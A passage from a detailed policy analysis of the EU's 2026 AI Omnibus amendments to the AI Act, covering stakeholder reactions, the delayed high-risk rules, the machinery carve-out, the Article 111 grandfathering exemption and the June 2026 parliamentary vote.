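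The changes that negotiators added later had the least preparation. The working document could not have assessed the machinery carve-out or the new definition of a safety component as part of the plan. At least one official adviser also gave its opinion too late to influence the talks. According to the footnotes of the final law, the Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional authorities, adopted its opinion on 7 May, the day the negotiators reached their deal.

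EDRi applied the same objection to the nudifier ban, although the ban made the Act stricter. The Act already lets the Commission propose changes to the list of banned practices every year, and EDRi wanted lawmakers to use that procedure and consult the people affected. It feared that a hurried ban would lead companies to block lawful sexual content and health information. It also argued that the developer of a general-purpose system should not be liable merely because somebody can bypass its safeguards, a position that happens to suit Big Tech.

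The final wording partly addresses that concern by protecting developers who have adequate safeguards. Others feared that the ban was too narrow. Glismann and Köver quote Ana Ornelas, from the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance, who was concerned that limiting it to "identifiable" people could create loopholes. With more time, lawmakers could have examined both problems, but victims would have had to wait longer for protection.

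The missing assessment is a serious fault regardless of who benefits from the deal. The charge that Europe gave in is also harder to test, because the Commission never published a comparison of how each change would affect large technology companies, manufacturers and smaller firms.

### What the critics conceded

The critics acknowledged that the final deal was better than they had feared. BEUC said negotiators had "blocked the most harmful proposed changes", and welcomed keeping toys and medical devices under the Act and the shorter grace period for marking AI-generated content. EDRi wrote of the plan to end registration, "One of the worst Commission proposals was stopped". ECNL made a similar point under the heading "Worst changes averted", and Naranjo and Day called the survival of most of the registration duty the only good news.

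EDRi and ECNL also welcomed the decision to keep fundamental rights impact assessments, which public bodies and some companies must carry out before they use a high-risk system. Some industry groups had wanted to abolish them. Under the final text, an organisation can refer to relevant parts of the data protection assessment it has already made. EDRi worries that some organisations will treat this as a reason to skip the wider questions, such as whether people can challenge a decision. ECNL had recommended such cross-references in its guide to these assessments.

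Lawmakers refused several things that companies had requested, which counts against the claim that Europe simply gave in. EDRi still urged Parliament to reject the deal and told politicians not to present "limited damage control as victories". It was comparing the deal with the original Act rather than with the Commission's proposal, and the deal is weaker than the Act on registration and machinery.

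## May 2026: what technology companies and manufacturers said they had gained

Businesses agreed about the delay but about little else. Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026) reported on 8 May that they had unanimously welcomed the later dates, but that industry associations had wanted more changes for industrial AI. Newman's *Deal over EU's AI omnibus package represents political victory for business* (2026), published by the legal news service MLex, described the deal as a win for companies in general. Among the companies' own associations, those representing manufacturers were mostly pleased, while two lobby groups whose members include Big Tech companies said they were disappointed.

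### Relief among machine makers

DigitalEurope called the deal "a major win for Europe's manufacturers". Its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, said "Draghi 1, Red Tape 0", referring to Mario Draghi's report on the EU economy. The association also said its joint letter in March had helped bring about the deal.

DigitalEurope said the machinery carve-out would save a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in the first year. This estimate is almost certainly too high, because DigitalEurope's March letter gave the same figure as the initial cost of complying with the whole Act.

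*AI Act Omnibus*, from the German industry federation BDI, also welcomed "much-needed planning certainty" and said that several of the smaller changes, such as the clearer definition of high-risk systems, "directly reflect input from industrial stakeholders". This is an unusually open claim of influence, and it comes from a federation of manufacturers. The Act's test for high-risk systems still applies to machines, so BDI was less accurate when it wrote that the carve-out meant AI in machinery would no longer automatically count as high-risk.

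A week after the deal, the organisers of the Hannover Messe trade fair reported relief among German machine builders in *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry* (2026). The article also repeated the business magazine *WirtschaftsWoche*'s question of whether the deal was a breakthrough for industrial AI or only the end of a convenient excuse. The organisers themselves thought companies could no longer blame slow progress on unclear rules.

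The deal solved only part of the problem for Siemens, because it did not change the EU's data laws. In April, Siemens chief executive Roland Busch had said that most of the company's €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of European regulation, according to The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026). He objected to the Data Act as well as the AI Act, and called it "complete nonsense" to treat machine data like personal data.

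### More certainty for banks and retailers

Banks use AI to assess borrowers, so many are deployers of high-risk systems and some are providers. They welcomed the delay to the rules for these systems, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026), although from August they still had to tell customers when they were talking to a chatbot.

Banks cared about the form of the delay as well as its length. In a January position paper, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a finance industry lobby group, objected to the Commission's movable starting date because guidelines and standards might appear at different times. Banks could then have faced several unknown deadlines, each only six months after the relevant document came out. AFME asked for a fixed date of 2 December 2027 instead, and lawmakers chose that date.

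EuroCommerce, which represents retailers and wholesalers, called the deal "a positive step towards greater legal certainty", according to EUbusiness' *Retail sector welcomes legal clarity on AI*. It made its support conditional on a clear final text and timely guidance. Retailers probably gain less from the delay than banks do, since EuroCommerce says the sector widely uses low-risk systems. The delay matters to a supermarket chain mainly if the chain uses AI to hire or manage staff.

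Germany's digital association, Bitkom, made a similar point about the high-risk rules. In *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026), board member Susanne Dehmel said the delay created "more legal certainty" and the deal was a good signal for industrial AI. But she said the transparency rules would cause "unnecessary uncertainty", because official guidance on them was due only shortly before they applied.

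BDI, EuroCommerce and Bitkom all said that the deal reduced uncertainty, but none said that the uncertainty was over. All three were still waiting for something else, such as guidance, standards or details of how the new rules would work in practice.

### Disappointment among the technology lobbies

On the day of the deal, CCIA Europe welcomed the delay but called it the "bare minimum" because the standards were still missing. Its head of AI policy, Boniface de Champris, found it disappointing to see "so much effort and political grandstanding yield so few results". CCIA complained that negotiators had kept the registration of self-exempted systems and refused a 12-month grace period for marking and labelling AI-generated content.

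CCIA said that developers and deployers would have "almost no time to comply by 2 August". This was true for new image and text generators and for organisations that have to label deepfakes, but providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* confirms that the deal postponed no other transparency duty.

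BSA, the software industry's association, was just as unhappy. Its policy director, Hadrien Valembois, said in *EU AI Simplification Effort Falls Short of Commission’s Ambition* (2026) that the agreement "dilutes or reverses" many of the Commission's measures. He counted only two true simplifications, the high-risk delay and the machinery carve-out, which was not in the Commission's proposal. He left out the wider permission to use sensitive data to counter bias, which Google and ITI had requested and largely received.

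ITI, CCIA, BSA and Dot Europe all signed the joint letter of 10 April, so they had made the same requests before the final talks. DigitalEurope, which did not sign, represents both Big Tech companies and manufacturers, so its approval of the deal does not show which group was satisfied. However, its statement on the deal discusses machinery, medical devices and connected devices, and does not mention registration or marking.

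The camps are easier to tell apart by who signed the two joint letters than by who belongs to any one association. Only ACEA, the carmakers' association, signed both DigitalEurope's March letter and BSA's April letter. Both groups of signatories asked for all the product laws to move to Section B, but only the April group mentioned registration and marking.

### The medical technology sector's complaint

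Medical device makers wanted the same treatment as machine makers and did not get it. "This is not the outcome MedTech Europe sought," the sector's association wrote in *AI Act deal lands* (2026). Together with DigitalEurope and COCIR, which represents makers of medical imaging equipment and healthcare software, it had appealed directly to Commission President von der Leyen and the member states' ambassadors. It attributed the different outcomes to "sustained pressure from Germany" that had benefited industrial AI.

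This supports the view that Merz's backing mattered more than access to officials. The medical technology companies had that access and made much the same argument about double regulation as the machine makers. The separate reform of the medical device laws may also have made it easier for the Council to refuse them.

Four weeks later, on 4 June, MedTech Europe sounded more positive about the agreement, noting that the delay reflected one of its key recommendations. It said the rules had been delayed from August 2026 to August 2028, but those for AI in medical devices had been due in August 2027, so its members gained one year rather than two.

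### What each group had asked for

Documents written before the deal are a better test than statements made after it, because the people who wrote them did not yet know what they would get. One of the most useful is a position paper that the machinery association VDMA sent to members of the German parliament on 22 April, according to *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2026), an entry in the Bundestag's lobby register.

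VDMA wrote that the "most elegant" solution was to treat all the product laws like those in Section B, but that "at least" the Machinery Regulation had to move there. It preferred to keep the original rules if lawmakers could not agree on a substantial simplification, because a halfway solution might only add confusion. Two weeks later, the negotiators agreed to move only the Machinery Regulation, the minimum VDMA had asked for.

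The paper also shows that the Council presidency, then held by Cyprus, had proposed a mechanism for the other eleven product laws before the failed session of 28 April, since VDMA was commenting on that proposal. In that version, the Commission would have limited the AI Act's duties through implementing acts. VDMA objected that the Council would have little power to stop these and said it would be better to use delegated acts, which the final law does.

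VDMA would have preferred a simple clause giving more specific product laws precedence over the AI Act wherever they covered the same risk. Siemens Healthineers had rejected that kind of clause a day earlier, so even German manufacturers disagreed about the best solution.

The table compares the main requests with the final law. The requests from Meta, Google and ITI date from the Commission's call for evidence in autumn 2025. In April, MedTech Europe had welcomed the delay as "a pragmatic necessity" in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*.

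| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the high-risk rules | Signatories of both joint letters, AFME, MedTech Europe | Granted: 16 months for stand-alone systems, 12 for product-embedded ones |
| Delay them again if standards or guidelines are late | AFME | Refused |
| Pass the delay as a separate law | DigitalEurope and its co-signatories, AFME | Refused |
| Pause the whole Act | Meta | Refused: the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force |
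| End registration of self-exempted systems | BSA, CCIA, ITI, Dot Europe and their co-signatories, AFME | Refused, although the form is shorter |
| 12-month grace period for marking AI content, including for new generators | BSA, CCIA, ITI, Dot Europe and their co-signatories | Partly granted: four months, for existing generators only |
| Grace period for labelling deepfakes | BSA, CCIA, ITI, Dot Europe and their co-signatories | Refused |
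| Permission to use sensitive data against bias in all systems and models | Google, ITI | Partly granted: all systems and models, but under a stricter test |
| Exempt all regulated products from the direct rules | Signatories of both joint letters | Partly granted: one law of twelve, and a way to limit duplicate duties under the others |
| Exempt at least machinery | VDMA | Granted |
| Exempt medical devices | MedTech Europe, Siemens Healthineers | Refused |

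The lobby groups got a delay, but not in the form they first requested. In autumn 2025, CCIA and DigitalEurope asked for at least 12 months after the standards became available. Because the start date is now fixed at 2 December 2027, companies selling stand-alone systems will get those 12 months only if the standards are ready by 2 December 2026. By April 2026, the technology associations had accepted fixed dates.

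techUK's *EU AI Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026), from Britain's technology trade association, lists the grace period for marking among the transition periods that negotiators narrowed. AFME had also asked for relief for new systems built on older ones. Under the final rules, a bank that launched its own text generator in September 2026 had to mark the output immediately, even if it had built the tool on a chatbot whose own provider had until December.

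### Whether the disappointed lobbies lost

CCIA and BSA may have been disappointed because Big Tech lost, and the table gives this reading some support. Their complaints about registration and marking were accurate, and the two requests that negotiators granted in full, the delay and the machinery carve-out, had strong support from European manufacturers. Technology companies and their associations mostly did poorly when they asked for something that manufacturers had not made a priority. The main exception is the wider use of sensitive data.

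But CCIA and BSA were comparing the deal with the Commission's proposal or their own requests. Compared with the original Act, Big Tech companies also gained, including through later compliance dates for any high-risk systems they sell. The Commission estimated that the delay would save companies hundreds of times as much money as ending registration, so the associations' loss on registration was very small in financial terms.

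There is also good evidence for the opposite reading, that lobby groups always ask for more and so their disappointment means little. In March, CCIA Europe welcomed the plan to delay the high-risk rules until December 2027 and August 2028 and called realistic deadlines "essential". In May, it called the same dates the bare minimum. DigitalEurope and Bitkom praised the deal and complained about medical devices in the same statements.

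These groups also had good reason not to sound satisfied, since declaring victory would have made it harder to ask for further changes. CCIA asked the Commission in its statement for quick and proportionate guidance, and BSA asked the EU to do "more and better" in the coming Digital Fitness Check.

But the associations' disappointment was not only a habit, because their tone varied broadly in line with their results. VDMA's minimum demand became law, and German machine builders were relieved. The medical device makers got the delay but no exemption, and their association was disappointed. The technology associations got the delay but little of what they wanted on registration and marking, and were the most critical.

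Markeviciute (2026), a commentator who wanted more deregulation, also found the deal limited. Her article *Imperfect AI Omnibus arrives. All eyes turn to Digital Omnibus* called the carve-out for machinery alone "a far more modest outcome than expected". She is not neutral, because the parent organisation of her publication, EU Tech Loop, had signed an industry letter on the Data Omnibus.

The table shows that Big Tech did not dictate the deal, since Parliament and the Council refused requests that its associations had made openly and repeatedly. It also shows that these associations got some of what they wanted. It cannot show why a request succeeded, especially the delay, which almost every industry wanted. It also leaves out anything that companies asked for only in private.

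### Which companies benefited

Machine makers gained most clearly, because they got both the delay and a carve-out that applies only to them. *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks*, by the British think tank BISI, names large manufacturers in Germany and France as the main beneficiaries of the carve-out, and adds that the economic shift also favours Big Tech. The carve-out also benefits smaller machine makers and would benefit a Big Tech company that sold factory robots, but most Big Tech companies earn their money elsewhere.

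The delay also benefits many others, including banks, employers and a small recruitment software company in Lyon, which has far fewer lawyers than Microsoft to prepare for the rules.

It is less clear whether makers of phones and other connected devices gained. DigitalEurope said negotiators had "dropped the ball" for Europe's "connectivity champions", because radio equipment stayed in Section A. It also welcomed clarifications that could reduce uncertainty for these companies. The clarifications could benefit Apple and Google too.

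The deal was mixed for companies that develop general-purpose models. It gave them relief on sensitive data and marking, but it also strengthened the AI Office, banned nudifiers and gave the companies new duties to their customers. Several of the changes they wanted most, including clearer permission to train AI on personal data, were in a separate proposal, the Data Omnibus. Three days after the deal, Markeviciute wrote that governments in the Council had already weakened that proposal and that 16 associations were asking them to reverse course.

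## May 2026: how Parliament, Council and Commission defended the deal

In their press releases of 7 May, Parliament said the deal kept the AI Act's design, the Council said it gave companies legal certainty, and the Commission said it helped innovation without making people less safe. None of the releases mentioned Big Tech. The three institutions justified the delay by saying that the technical standards were not ready, so companies could not know exactly how to comply.

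### What the three institutions said

In its press release on the deal, Parliament said the aim was to make compliance easier while keeping the Act's "main provisions and risk-based approach". The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026) makes the same claim but uses the phrase "core provisions".

Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, spoke for the Council, which Cyprus was chairing. In the Council's press release, which the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York republished as EACCNY's *AI*, she said the agreement "ensures legal certainty" and reduces companies' recurring administrative costs. She also presented the speed of the talks, which critics had faulted, as an achievement, saying the deal came "well within the set deadline".

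The Council added that lawmakers had "broadly maintained the thrust of the Commission's proposal", though the software association BSA had complained that they had not. The Council was right about the length of the delay, but its press release also showed that lawmakers had reversed the Commission's proposals on registration and on the test for using sensitive data.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, said the deal made it easier to innovate "without lowering the bar on safety", according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen welcomed a "simple, innovation-friendly environment for our European AI ecosystem" in a post on X, which the news site 150sec reproduced. But the later dates also help companies from outside Europe, because they apply to anyone who sells a high-risk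 system in the EU.

### A pause or a preserved structure

Parliament's two lead negotiators described the same text quite differently. In the June debate before the final vote, Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right EPP, told entrepreneurs and engineers, "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to Parliament's June press release. Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026) reports that she also told the chamber, "We have over-regulated Europe".

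Michael McNamara, of the liberal group Renew, said the law extended "certain timelines while preserving the AI Act's architecture". He called the machinery carve-out a "limited change" with clear safeguards and gave more attention to the nudifier ban. On the day of the deal he had told AFP that the EU had "drawn a red line", according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026).

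McNamara's description is closer to the text. The deal mainly paused the high-risk rules. It also postponed the marking duty for existing generators and the deadline for national regulatory sandboxes, but Parliament's June press release noted that most of the Act would start to apply on 2 August 2026. The two negotiators also disagreed about what should happen next. If Europe has over-regulated, the delay is a first correction and more should follow, but if the Act's structure is sound, lawmakers only needed to fix the timetable.

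Kokalari's colleague Axel Voss clearly took the first view. In the EPP Group's *Agreement reached* (2026), he welcomed a "regulatory pause" and said the EU should generally avoid additional requirements for AI in sector-specific laws. That position is hard to reconcile with the deal, which obliges the Commission to write AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. McNamara's "clear safeguards" are largely those requirements.

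Renew was divided too. McNamara said he was "relieved" that the agreement maintained protections (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026, *AI Omnibus deal puts an end to “nudifiers”*). His German colleague Svenja Hahn wanted to take more sectors out of the Act, but said this was "not possible with the member states". The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg reports that Kristian Vigenin, a negotiator for the Social Democrats, said in the June debate that Europe should develop AI according to its own model, combining competitiveness with fundamental rights.

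The Greens were much more critical of the deal in June than in May. On 7 May, Greens/EFA said they had protected fundamental rights impact assessments, the reporting of energy use and the rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT. Their negotiator Kim van Sparrentak welcomed that everyone now had "clarity on when and how the AI Act applies". In the June debate, however, the Greens and The Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had not needed to reopen the Act, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The two statements are compatible, since a group can dislike a law and still be glad to have improved it.

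Groups further right complained that the deal did too little. The European Conservatives and Reformists decided to abstain, and the Patriots tried to have Parliament reject the agreement but lost by 468 votes to 135. Europe of Sovereign Nations, the smallest far-right group, also wanted more simplification, as did Renew. So the deal's firmest defenders were the negotiators who had made it, though they disagreed on whether it was a first step or a final adjustment.

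### Whether the risk-based approach survived

Parliament's claim is easiest to test level by level, with the separate rules for general-purpose models added at the end.

| Part of the Act | Which systems it covers | Duties | Maximum fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | More than before, because of the nudifier ban | Original bans unchanged | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Same list of uses | Same main requirements, 16 months later | Unchanged, except for small mid-caps |
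| Product-embedded high-risk systems | Fewer: machinery has left, and the definition of a safety component is narrower | Same main requirements for the other eleven product laws, a year later, but the Commission can limit duplicates | The Act's fines no longer apply to machine makers; otherwise unchanged, except for small mid-caps |
| Systems with transparency duties | Unchanged | Unchanged, with four extra months to mark the output of existing generators | Unchanged, except for small mid-caps |
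| All other systems | Unchanged | Weaker duty to train staff | No specific change |
| General-purpose models | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The claim is well supported for the bans, the transparency duties and the model rules. In *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act*, Simmons & Simmons advised companies to prioritise the transparency duties because these would still start in August 2026.

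Keeping the timetable for models had immediate practical value. In spring 2026, the US developer Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos because it feared that hackers could exploit it. The Commission had met the company several times without gaining access to the model. A spokesperson told AFP that the Commission would obtain access, if necessary, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. The general pause that Meta wanted might have delayed those powers.

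The law also widened the range of breaches for which some large companies can be fined. The AI Office can fine the companies it supervises, many of them Big Tech, for breaking any provision of the Act that applies to them, including provisions missing from the Act's ordinary list of finable breaches.

The deal kept the substance of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems. The law firm Steptoe likewise concluded that the law maintained the Act's core requirements. Linklaters, another law firm, said in *Omnibus agreement* that the original proposals made only "modest simplifications", which the negotiators then scaled back. But the rules do not protect anybody until they apply. Between August 2026 and December 2027, the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants has none of the duties attached to high-risk systems, even though the tool is classed as one.

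The weaker training duty reduces protection, but it does not really contradict Parliament's claim. The duty applies to every provider and deployer, whatever their systems do, so it was never part of the scheme in which duties grow with risk.

The claim is weakest for AI in products. Lawmakers justified the machinery carve-out by citing possible overlaps between two laws, the "specific nature" of the sector and the need to simplify. They did not say that machines were less dangerous than lifts or toys. As a result, the Act's rules no longer apply directly to a robot arm that can crush somebody, but still apply to a lift door that can injure somebody. Parliament can fairly reply that the original Act already treated aircraft in much the same way and that the Commission must provide a consistent level of protection, but lawmakers still drew this line by industry rather than by risk.

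Lawmakers defended the narrower definition of a safety component by saying that the old one could make systems high-risk "beyond what is justified" by the risk-based approach. Their argument is reasonable for a program that only makes a machine more convenient to use, because AI whose failure would endanger people still counts as a safety component.

### How late the standards were

The delay to the high-risk rules needs more justification than the rest of the deal, because it affects many more people than the machinery carve-out. In the recitals of the EU's amending law, lawmakers repeated the Commission's argument that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because standards, authorities and assessment bodies were not ready on time.

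They did not claim that compliance was impossible. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and the Act's requirements had been public since 2024. A company could, for example, have designed its own test for errors in a credit-scoring system. But it would have risked having to redo the work once the standards came out, and small firms can least afford that.

The standards were in fact delayed. They were due in August 2025, but that October CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an "exceptional package of measures" to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, 14 to 16 months late. Six drafts were so far behind that the two standards bodies asked for a small group of experts to finish them. They also decided to let a draft go straight to publication after a positive vote at the public enquiry stage, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. That draft, which covers quality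 management, was among the first to reach public enquiry.

Even if CEN and CENELEC met the new target, the standards would arrive two to five months after the original starting date for stand-alone systems. Companies would then have to wait for the Commission, which reviews each published standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal if it accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. Following a standard gives a presumption of conformity only after it is listed. If CEN and CENELEC published a standard in December 2026 and the review took six months, a provider could rely on it from June 2027, six months before the new deadline but ten months after the old one.

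Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, lists several causes. The standards were complex, the standards bodies had limited resources and the timetable was already tight. The committee responsible, one of the largest and most diverse in memory, had to reach consensus. Some of the Act's requirements had no equivalent in existing international work. When Smith wrote, public consultation on the first drafts in 2025 was only a possibility, and he already thought the standards were unlikely to be adopted before 2026.

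These causes suggest that the EU set itself an unrealistic timetable, not that Big Tech invented the problem. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, a year before lawmakers finished the Act, so the experts began work on requirements that could still change.

### What the late standards do not explain

The argument is much stronger for stand-alone systems than for AI in products. The rules for products were originally due in August 2027, at least seven months after the new target for the standards. The deal shortened the gap between the two starting dates from twelve months to eight, although lawmakers said they wanted to preserve it. Manufacturers had a better argument for the extra year, because many also needed an outside body to check their products and certification could take a year or two.

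The shortage of assessment bodies explains even less about stand-alone systems. Of the systems on the stand-alone list, only biometric ones currently need such a body, according to a recital. Providers of hiring or credit-scoring tools can assess their own systems, so they did not have to wait for an assessor.

National authorities were the other missing part. Governments should have named them by August 2025, and the Commission's proposal on IPEX mentions delays. The amending law does not give the number of countries that were late, so the size of the problem is hard to judge. The late governments also sit in the Council, so they were voting on a delay they had helped to cause, while companies and the public had no control over whether an authority existed.

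Lawmakers also postponed duties that do not depend on technical standards, such as an employer's duty to tell staff that it is using a high-risk system and a public body's duty to assess how a system might affect people's rights. The AI Office must provide a questionnaire that could help with these assessments. The Greens were right that the assessments survived the negotiations, but the duty to carry them out now also starts in December 2027. The data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties. Lawmakers could have delayed only the technical requirements, although deployers would then have had to identify high-risk systems before providers had fully documented them.

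In September 2026, a contributor to Verfassungsblog (2026), a website on constitutional law, raised a different objection, arguing that the Act's main problems are about its design, including its reliance on harmonised standards, and "not, for the most part, about timing". If so, companies may find the high-risk rules nearly as difficult in December 2027 as they would have in August 2026.

Much of the harm from the delay falls on the people the rules are meant to protect. Verdict's *EU AI Act delays* points out that patients and applicants for jobs or loans remain exposed to biased or opaque systems while the companies that sell them get "breathing room". Data protection and discrimination law still give these people some protection, but a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination usually has to find evidence afterwards. The AI Act would have required the provider to check its data and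 test the system before selling it.

### Systems that may never have to comply

The delay could be permanent for some systems. Under Article 111 of the Act, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Soares (2026) described how the delay would widen this exemption in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Tech Policy Press, 2 April).

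Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of Parliament, told Soares the exemption was a "loophole" that gave companies an incentive to launch their riskiest systems early, because the AI Act imposes the most duties on those systems. Laura Caroli, the former parliamentary adviser, said a hiring system launched before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory expected a large share of the high-risk systems launched before that date would never have to comply.

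*Article 111, EU AI Act* originally exempted systems on the market before 2 August 2026. The final text replaces that date with the dates on which the high-risk rules now start. As the Commission had proposed, a single unit sold before the relevant date exempts the whole type and model.

Take a tool that ranks CVs, which its developer first sells in the EU on 1 November 2027, a month before the rules begin.

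| Date | What happens | Under the original Act | Under the amended Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2027 | A retailer buys the first copy | The high-risk rules apply | The rules have not started |
| 2 December 2027 | The new starting date | The rules still apply | The tool is exempt |
| 1 March 2029 | A hotel chain buys an identical copy | The rules still apply | This copy is exempt too |
| 1 June 2029 | The developer fundamentally redesigns how the tool ranks people | The rules still apply | The developer must comply in full |

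The retailer and the hotel chain also avoid the Act's duties for employers until the redesign. If the developer had first sold the tool on 3 December 2027, it would have had to comply from that day. Selling a product about a month earlier could therefore keep it outside the high-risk rules for years.

The change is larger for AI in products. The original clause set the exemption cut-off at August 2026 for these systems too, although their duties did not start until August 2027. A lift control system first sold in January 2027 would have had to comply seven months later. The deal delayed the duties for products by one year and the cut-off by two, to 2 August 2028, so that system is now exempt while its design remains unchanged.

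The rules are stricter for systems intended for public authorities. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the system has not changed. (Soares gives 31 December 2030, but the amended clause sets the earlier date.) Lawmakers did not change this deadline, so the longest exemption for stand-alone systems in public use fell from four years to two years and eight months.

This exception covers many of the uses that worry civil liberties groups most, such as policing, migration and decisions on public benefits. It does not cover a system meant only for private employers, banks or insurers, and Caroli's example is such a system.

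How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. According to a recital of the original Act, reproduced on Springlex, the term is equivalent to "substantial modification", which the Act uses elsewhere. Software companies update their products often, and a developer that replaced the AI model behind its hiring tool might well lose the exemption, though one that made a small correction probably would not. Vranken's prediction that many systems will never comply is therefore possible but uncertain, since it depends on companies being able to keep selling an old design in a market that changes quickly.

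According to the same recital, the original reasons for exempting older systems were to give companies legal certainty and time to adapt, and to let users keep systems they already relied on. Those are good reasons to protect a system that a bank bought in 2023, but much weaker reasons to protect one launched in November 2027 by a developer that had known about the requirements since the Act entered into force more than three years earlier. Lawmakers could have delayed the duties but kept the old cut-off date. Systems launched after August 2026 would then have had until December 2027 to comply, or August 2028 for products, and companies would have gained little by rushing to market.

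### Why the dates became fixed

The Commission's plan for a movable starting date might have given companies selling stand-alone systems only six months' notice. In *A view from Brussels*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, Isabelle Roccia called the movable deadline "clunky and uncertain" for developers, their customers and regulators. Banks and the data protection authorities made similar objections. With fixed dates, companies had almost 19 months' notice of the December 2027 deadline.

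Casovan reports in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that Parliament, the Council and the Commission had all agreed on fixed starting dates before the talks broke down on 28 April. Lawmakers did not explain in the recitals why they preferred fixed dates to a movable one, but Parliament said in its press release on the deal that the postponement was meant "to prevent legal uncertainty". With fixed dates, the Commission can no longer influence when the rules start by deciding when the standards are good enough, and companies cannot lobby it over that decision.

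This addresses the critics' concern that a temporary delay could keep getting longer, although lawmakers can always pass another amendment. It does nothing for people who go without protection until December 2027, and they may wait longer than they would have under the Commission's plan. Under that plan, the rules for stand-alone systems would have started around the end of June 2027, five months earlier, if the Commission had decided at the end of 2026 that enough help was available.

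A fixed date may also make the Article 111 problem worse. Under the Commission's plan, a company hoping to launch just before the rules began would have had to guess when that would be. Under the deal, it knows the date in advance. Lawmakers accepted this risk in return for certainty, which benefits opportunistic developers as well as honest ones.

The new dates also depend on the standards bodies finishing their work. Casovan says Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee drafting the AI standards, had hoped lawmakers would not change the structure of the high-risk rules, because doing so could undermine years of work. McNamara had warned Soares that moving AI rules into separate product laws could delay standards in those sectors. The negotiators avoided most of that disruption by moving only machinery. The full transfer that Parliament had voted for could have further delayed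 the standards, whose lateness was the main reason for the new dates.

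## May to December 2026: adoption and later judgements

The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would otherwise have started. Attempts to reopen the compromise failed, but it had far less support in Parliament in June than the negotiating mandate had in March.

### The steps to law

The member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). Parliament's two lead committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. White & Case dates the signing to 8 July and publication to 24 July.

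The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) republished the Council's statement on the final vote under the title *Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Cyprus's deputy minister Marilena Raouna called the law a step "towards a more competitive European Union" and proof that Europe could act with "unity, ambition and speed". According to the statement, the Commission will use implementing acts to limit overlapping duties for products such as toys and lifts, but the final law requires delegated acts.

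### Who abstained in June

Parliament adopted the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. In March, 569 members had voted for the mandate and 23 had abstained. Votes against rose by just 12, so most of the lost support turned into abstentions. The roll call on HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows where the abstentions came from.

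| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Social Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/EFA | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Members outside any group | 9 | 14 | 5 |

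The Conservatives and Reformists, the Patriots and Europe of Sovereign Nations cast 135 of the 174 abstentions. That was at least 112 more than they cast in March, when there were 23 abstentions in total.

All three thought the law did too little for business. According to Pisonero Hernández, the Polish member Piotr Müller said in the debate that the Conservatives and Reformists would abstain because the law did not go far enough in simplifying the rules and supporting AI development. Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules* describes amendments that Müller's group had tabled. One would have specified that the Act does not cover research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, which largely repeats an exemption in the original Act. Another would have tied the high-risk label to a genuine safety function. Parliament never voted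 on them, because a majority backed the compromise.

The groups have understandably changed their position since March. Under the mandate, the AI Act would have stopped applying directly to products covered by any of the twelve product laws, while the deal made that change only for machinery.

Opposition from the left was smaller. The Left cast more than half of the votes against. The Greens and The Left had both told the chamber that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", but about three-quarters of the Greens who voted supported the law. Both groups welcomed the nudifier ban, which may explain the Greens' support. In Pisonero Hernández's account of the debate, the blackmail remark was the closest any group came to blaming outside pressure, but she does not report whom the two groups were accusing.

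French members stood out, as 57 of the 73 who took part abstained and only seven voted in favour. Szczepanski (2026) reports in *AI Omnibus: A Vote Less Consensus-Driven Than It Seems* that the French liberals and Socialists largely abstained, and that some of the Socialists voted against. The roll call does not record reasons, and the two delegations may well have had opposite reasons. Renew, the liberals' group, wanted more simplification.

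Most of those who abstained belonged to groups that wanted looser rules, so the jump in abstentions was not a protest against Big Tech's influence.

### Verdicts after the vote

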